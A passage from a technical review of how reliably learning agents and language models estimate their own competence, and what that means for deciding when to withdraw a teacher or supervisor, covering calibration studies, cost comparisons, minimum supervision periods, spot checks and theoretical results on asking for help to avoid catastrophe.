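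A language model can report its own chance of success in words, which takes far less work than a long series of solo tests. Several recent studies measured whether such reports are accurate. A competence trigger could use this kind of estimate, though none of the studies involved withdrawing a teacher.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

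In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine jobs in a row, each of which it had a 50% chance of being able to do. A completed job earned $1 and a failed one lost $1, and the model could see the results of its earlier jobs. After nine offers, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet did not get better at telling easy jobs from hard ones, so its gain came from accepting fewer jobs. An engineer could get the same effect by raising the threshold for a handover.

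*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, once from the task and the existing code and once from the finished solution.

| Model | True success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
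|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The AUROC was slightly lower for all three models after they had seen the solution, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution leads the model to give less weight to how hard the task is. Asking the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points.

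For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction did even better, cutting the calibration error of the later predictions from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction only rescales the predictions, so it does not improve their ranking, which has an AUROC of 0.58. With an AUROC that low, most corrected predictions would probably lie close to the average of 35%, and a trigger set at 80% would almost never fire. The correction therefore prevents early handovers here but does not identify the tasks on which the model is ready.

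These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. On one set of tasks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. Students in the distillation experiments are usually small models too, so their estimates of their own competence may be among the least reliable.

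### Confidence in the middle of an attempt

A trigger that hands over control during an attempt needs a good estimate of competence before the attempt ends. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in long research tasks, such as finding an obscure fact on the web. Five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters tried each task eight times and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining several measures did not help.

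They attribute this to the models often changing direction. On the main web-search benchmark, 87% of attempts contained at least one abandoned line of search, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Confidence at step 10 may therefore describe a plan that the model drops at step 12. After the last change of direction, confidence became steadily more informative. Tasks with fewer possible routes might allow earlier warnings, but on tasks like these an estimate is most useful for deciding whether to accept a finished attempt.

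In the programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's estimates fell during 97% of attempts and GPT's during 71%, but they fell by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on other programming tasks, where all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model do the judging. The change in confidence did not reliably predict how an attempt would end in either study.

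### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

A student's self-assessment also changes during the training that the trigger is supposed to monitor. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions that combine several facts. One version earned reward only for correct answers. Another also earned reward for accurate confidence:

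reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which makes reporting the true probability the best strategy. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and reporting 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. A model rewarded only for correct answers gets 0.6 on average whatever confidence it reports.

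The table shows results on the training task and averages over six other sets of questions.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for correctness | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC, training task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
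| AUROC, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the training task, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. If the whole error is overconfidence, adding it to accuracy gives the average confidence, which rose from about 93% to 100%. The error then fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence, and a trigger set at 85% confidence would have fired before training began. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

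In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for correctness makes models far too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the changes that increase accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so their method separates the two objectives. In experiments on mathematics and programming, this method matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods tested. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward is highest for a model that is both as accurate as possible and calibrated. The two claims are compatible if the conflict arises during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

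An engineer can also choose the direction of the remaining error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some rewards that favor overconfidence and others that favor underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the intended direction. For a permanent handover, underconfidence would usually be the safer error because it keeps the teacher for longer.

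### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

Most of this training concerns single answers. Hathidara (2026) applied it to tasks with many steps in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. A 7-billion-parameter model did household tasks in ALFWorld and reported its chance of completing the task at every step. The training scored the model's confidence using the results of the repeated attempts GRPO already makes at each task, so it needed no extra attempts.

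Four versions of the reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the reduction came from the model learning to report low confidence, with its average falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because failed attempts last longer, only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model that always reported 6% would have had almost no calibration error.

Ranking also improved, though less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model had become better at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not become detectably better at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, although a model trained in a second simulator, TextWorld, did improve at this during the first few steps. Such an estimate could help decide which tasks still need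 a teacher, but in ALFWorld it was not shown to help decide when the teacher should step in.

Even in the group of steps with the highest confidence, confidence exceeded the actual success rate, and within the top 10%, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success. A handover threshold would fall in this range. Hathidara recommends relying on a broad band of high confidence instead of the very highest values.

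The ALFWorld experiment also doesn't show whether confidence would rise as competence does, because the model succeeded on about 20% of tasks both before and after training. A withdrawal trigger needs an estimate that stays accurate as a student improves from 20% to 80%, and a student that has learned to report low confidence could be slow to raise it.

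## What happens when the estimate is overconfident

Suppose a robot estimates that it gets past the stairs on 98% of its attempts, but its real success rate is 90%. A trigger set at 95% withdraws the teacher from the stairs. The robot then fails there five times as often as the engineer expected, and it no longer receives the advice that could have corrected it or shown that the estimate was wrong.

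### How the mistake locks itself in

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example of an error that a learner never discovers. An agent has to find the lowest-cost route of three, which cost 12, 13 and 14. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It starts with the route that costs 13. Several sets of weights fit the costs it observes there, and with one natural choice it estimates that both of the other routes cost 14. The agent therefore keeps taking the first route, where its predictions are correct, and never finds out that another route costs 12.

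A more careful learner works out which costs its data determine. From the first trip, it can prove that one of the two untried routes costs 14, but it can't determine the cost of the other. It tries that other route and finds that it costs 12.

A student that has stopped asking for advice can get stuck like the robot with the six-step route to the door. Falls are easier to correct, because a student that is still learning from reward gets a lower reward each time, and its estimate should eventually come down. But the student then gets help again only if the rule allows it. GATS withdraws its teacher permanently, and so does RetireOPD once its two conditions hold, whereas a student with an uncertainty trigger can start asking again.

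### Slower training and irreversible errors

Most experiments on withdrawing supervision take place in simulators, where the student can try again after every failure. Withdrawing supervision too early slows training, but the engineer can go back to an earlier copy of the student. A real robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable error. They measure safety by the chance of completing all T steps without one:

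chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

Here p₁ is the risk at the first step, p₂ the risk at the second if nothing has gone wrong yet, and so on. If each crossing has a 0.02% chance of wrecking the robot, the robot has an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. If the true risk is five times as high, that chance falls to 37%, even though the success rate per crossing falls only from 99.98% to 99.9%.

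### What a fivefold underestimate costs

When failures are recoverable, an engineer can compare average costs. If the teacher prevents every failure, the engineer should hand over when

probability of failure × harm per failure < cost of supervision

with everything measured per attempt. If the teacher sometimes fails too, the first term is the increase in the probability of failure after the teacher leaves.

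Suppose supervising one crossing costs 1 unit. The robot estimates a 2% chance of failure, but the true chance is 10%.

| Harm per failure | Estimated harm per crossing | True harm per crossing | Engineer's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2 | Hand over | Keep the teacher |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100 | Keep the teacher | Keep the teacher |

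The error changes the decision only if the loss from a failure is between 10 and 50 units. If the loss is smaller, a 10% failure rate is acceptable, and if it is larger, even 2% is too high.

Overconfidence is a risk in high-stakes tasks too, because the estimated failure rate will eventually be low enough for a handover as the student improves. If the engineer hands over once the estimated harm per crossing is 0.9, and the true failure rate is still five times the estimate, the true harm per crossing is 4.5 on average.

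| Harm per failure | Estimated failure rate | True failure rate | True harm per crossing | Average crossings to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 90% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.45% | 4.5 | 222 |

The average loss is the same in both tasks. In the first, the robot fails almost at once, and the engineer can bring the teacher back after losing 5 or 10 units. In the second, the robot has an even chance of completing about 150 crossings without an accident, so the handover may look right until the first failure causes a loss of 1,000 units.

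### When the schedule is wrong instead

A fixed schedule avoids errors in the student's self-estimate, but the engineer's forecast can still be badly wrong, as further results from the GATS experiments show. Huang and colleagues also trained students with the preset schedule from ATOD. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Reward alone | ATOD's schedule |
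|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| 1.5 billion and 14 billion | 61.9 | 47.7 |
| 3 billion and 7 billion | 53.0 | 61.2 |

The schedule added 8 points with the stronger teacher, but with the weaker teacher it lowered the larger student's score by 14 points. ATOD's original schedule never lowers the teacher's weight below 0.1, so some of the loss may come from never fully removing a weak teacher.

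### The cost of too little confidence

An underconfident learner stays supervised after it no longer needs to be. If the robot fails on 2% of crossings but estimates 10%, and a failure costs 20 units, the engineer pays 1 unit per crossing for supervision that prevents an average loss of 0.4. That wastes 0.6 units per crossing, while the opposite error, estimating 2% when the true rate is 10%, wastes 1 unit. Under this decision rule, underestimating the failure rate fivefold can waste up to four times the cost of supervision, while overestimating it fivefold can waste at most 0.8 times that cost.

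The comparison favors caution, but it leaves out the effect on learning. Supervision that never ends can keep the student at about the teacher's level, as in the GATS experiments.

It also assumes that the supervisor stays alert. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor robot experiment, people reported a lower workload with the policy that sent fewer alerts, although their workload was highest with no alerts. If a supervisor catches 95% of mistakes when alert and 75% when tired, five times as many get through when the supervisor is tired. By tiring the supervisor, needless requests could do as much damage as the overconfidence they were meant to prevent.

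### Minimum periods and solo tests

One simple safeguard is to keep the teacher for a minimum period, whatever the student's estimate, so that overconfidence can shorten only the supervision after that period. This would help with students whose measured uncertainty starts low, like those on CartPole that hardly asked for advice when they were performing worst.

Li, Littman and Walsh give a bound that can help set the length. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to have

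number of observations ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By this bound, 738 attempts are enough to keep the estimate's error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 185 are enough for 10 points. The attempts have to show what the student can do alone, and the bound assumes that the student's ability stays constant during them. Neither the GATS nor the RetireOPD experiments compared the same trigger with and without a minimum period, so they don't show how much a minimum period would help.

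There is better evidence for testing the student without the teacher. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield on, the same agent could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. So a student that had learned nothing could have a perfect safety record under supervision. Könighofer and colleagues also found that scores earned with a shield were misleading.

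Requiring two passes in a row greatly reduces the risk of releasing a student after one lucky test. But solo tests often miss rare failures. A robot that fails on 0.45% of crossings has a 56% chance of completing 128 of them without failing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 crossings without a failure.

### A cautious lower bound

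A trigger can also use a pessimistic estimate of competence instead of an average. If a student succeeds in 80% of 128 solo tests, the bound above guarantees only that its true success rate is at least 68%, with 95% confidence. An engineer who requires 74% would keep the teacher and continue testing.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to asking for help. Their agent saw images of handwritten digits and could either name one of the ten digits, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or ask for help, which always earned 0.25. After training, the researchers showed it images of clothes and letters. They never labelled the help action as safe, so the agent had to learn this from the action's constant reward.

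An ordinary agent uses one network to predict the reward for each action and picks the highest. Shown a picture of a boot, it guesses a digit instead of asking for help if any of the ten digits has a predicted reward above 0.25. The most cautious agent repeatedly draws 20 networks from a large collection and adjusts its policy to do well under the least favorable one. Suppose half of the networks predict a reward of 0.8 for calling the boot a 5, and the other half predict 0. An agent that used the average, 0.4, would guess, but the cautious agent asks for help because the lowest prediction is 0.

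The table shows how often each agent asked. The researchers computed the cautious policy in two ways, for a whole set of images together and for each image separately.

| Images | Ordinary agent, one image at a time | Cautious agent, whole set | Cautious agent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothes | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 1% | 6% | 68% |

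Caution reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar images, where every agent was right at least 96% of the time. Caution was weaker when one policy covered a whole set of images, because the least favorable network was then the worst on average across the set, not necessarily the worst for a particular image, such as a boot. When the cautious agent labeled a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like one, as o and s do.

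In another test, the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. The pessimistic method did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not seen enough data to learn that asking for help gave a reliable reward. The safeguard can therefore fail early in training, when an agent most needs its teacher. A minimum period of supervision could guard against this. The agent also learned nothing from the help it requested, so the experiment tests when to ask for help but not when to withdraw the teacher.

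A lower bound also depends on the accuracy of its margin. In the BabyAI experiment, the margin was often too small when the student might have asked for help.

### Random spot checks

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when conditions change after training. The student played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the student often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. The teacher was a program trained on the new levels.

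The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels. Five methods requested help when the student had low confidence in its action. All five did better than no help, but most of their requests came at the right-hand wall, after the student had already passed the coin. Requests at random steps, made equally often, worked significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought help early enough to guide the student to the coin. Random requests also did about as well as the best method based on detecting unusual observations.

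A well-timed rule could have done much better than random requests. The researchers trained one asking policy directly on images from the new levels, which an engineer usually could not do in advance. It requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not, and it beat every other method. A second policy, which received only the student's internal signals, requested help near ledges and ignored the coin. The student had probably never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough, so its confidence could not reveal that the coin had moved.

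Random spot checks avoid this blind spot because they don't depend on the student's estimate, but they find errors slowly. If a robot fails on 10% of crossings and a teacher watches a random 5% of all crossings, the teacher sees the first failure after 200 crossings on average. By then the robot has failed about 19 times unobserved. Spot checks are therefore most useful for errors that do little harm but would otherwise go unnoticed, such as taking a longer route than necessary.

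### Reactivation and reserved budgets

If conditions change after handover, the engineer may need to bring the teacher back. The CoinRun results suggest that the student's confidence can fall too late to warn of the change. Charpentier and colleagues found that noise in a student's actions can lower its reward without reliably raising its measured uncertainty. When the engineer knows about a change, such as a new room or new wheels, it is safer to bring the teacher back for another minimum period, whatever the student's estimate. A drop in the success rate can reveal a change the engineer didn't know about, but only after some failures. Trinh and colleagues tested requests for help under changed conditions, but not the return of a teacher that had left during training.

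A returning teacher also needs some of the advice budget. With 1,000 requests, an engineer could allow 800 during initial training and keep 200 for later, whereas early advising would leave none. Late advice can be valuable, as it was for the gridworld students that used advice novelty. But the budget experiments by Sahir, Ilhan, Shihab and their colleagues did not reserve requests for changed conditions, so they don't show how large a reserve should be.

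### Learners that know what they know

Theorists have proved that some learners can stop asking without becoming overconfident. In the "knows what it knows" framework, a learner receives one input at a time. It either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", in which case it observes the result, possibly with noise. Li, Littman and Walsh require two things:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth.
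2. The learner answers "I don't know" at most B times, whatever inputs it receives.

The limit B depends on the task. If the learner has a list of N possible rules and its observations have no noise, then B = N − 1, because the learner predicts only when all the remaining rules agree, and each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule. For estimating a single probability, B is the number of observations in the formula for the minimum period. For a weighted sum of d features with noisy observations, B grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

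Avoiding every confident mistake can take a very large number of requests for help. Suppose the unknown rule is that certain features, out of n possible ones, must all be present. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may need a number of requests that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million requests. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison use a compromise between the two kinds of learner for a student that has a teacher but also explores alone.

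The accuracy guarantee assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) extends the framework to learners that can represent their environment only approximately.

Deep networks that fit the same training data can give almost any answer to a new input, so a learner that waited for all such networks to agree might never stop asking for help. An ensemble compares only a few of them, and those few may agree because they had the same training. The robot's networks agreed for this reason before it had ever found the door.

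### A pessimistic learner with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyze an idealized agent that considers many possible models of the world and assigns a probability to each. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.
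3. It draws one model of the world and one of its teacher, the *mentor*, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor despite its caution. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, but the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

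A further result covers events that have never happened before, even if the engineer can't describe them in advance. The probability that the agent never causes a particular event of this kind for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The constant c relates w to the probability of a model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a guarantee of 99% requires β = 99.999%. An initial period of supervision would let the agent learn more about the world before it acts alone. If that raised w to 0.5, β = 99.95% would be enough.

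The guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's models, and the safety result covers only events that aren't too hard to compute. The performance results hold only in the limit and give no estimate of how long the agent will need its mentor. Calculating the probabilities is infeasible except for very simple sets of models. A deep ensemble may not contain a network that is close to the truth, so the worst outcome it predicts may be much better than the real worst case.

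### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of times a student asks for help grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the student is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if its mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and the student has asked about only a few. It has to guess in the rest, and it is wrong about half the time. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.025%, a million steps would include about 500,000 wrong guesses, which would cause about 125 catastrophes if the first did not end the run.

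They then prove a positive result under two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations:

extra risk from using advice for a similar situation ≤ L × distance between the situations

If L is 0.5 per meter, advice from a spot 10 centimeters away adds at most 5 percentage points of risk. The student learns the mentor's policy by asking for advice at random times with a fixed probability. It also asks whenever no advice from a nearby situation supports the action it is about to take. The random requests limit the number of mistakes, and the requests in unfamiliar situations limit the harm of each one. The mentor never hands over control permanently, because an unfamiliar situation always triggers a new request.

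If the student acts for T steps and each situation is described by n numbers, the student's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so requests become a smaller share of steps as T grows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to students that also have to earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. The total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the number of requests both grow roughly as

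T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table shows what this means for requests over a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers describing each situation | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the bound would allow a request on almost every step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of requests.

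Their student also needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which deep networks don't provide. In CoinRun, a detector that examined the raw images did barely better than the methods based on confidence. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin may have covered too few pixels for a change in its position to make the image look unfamiliar.
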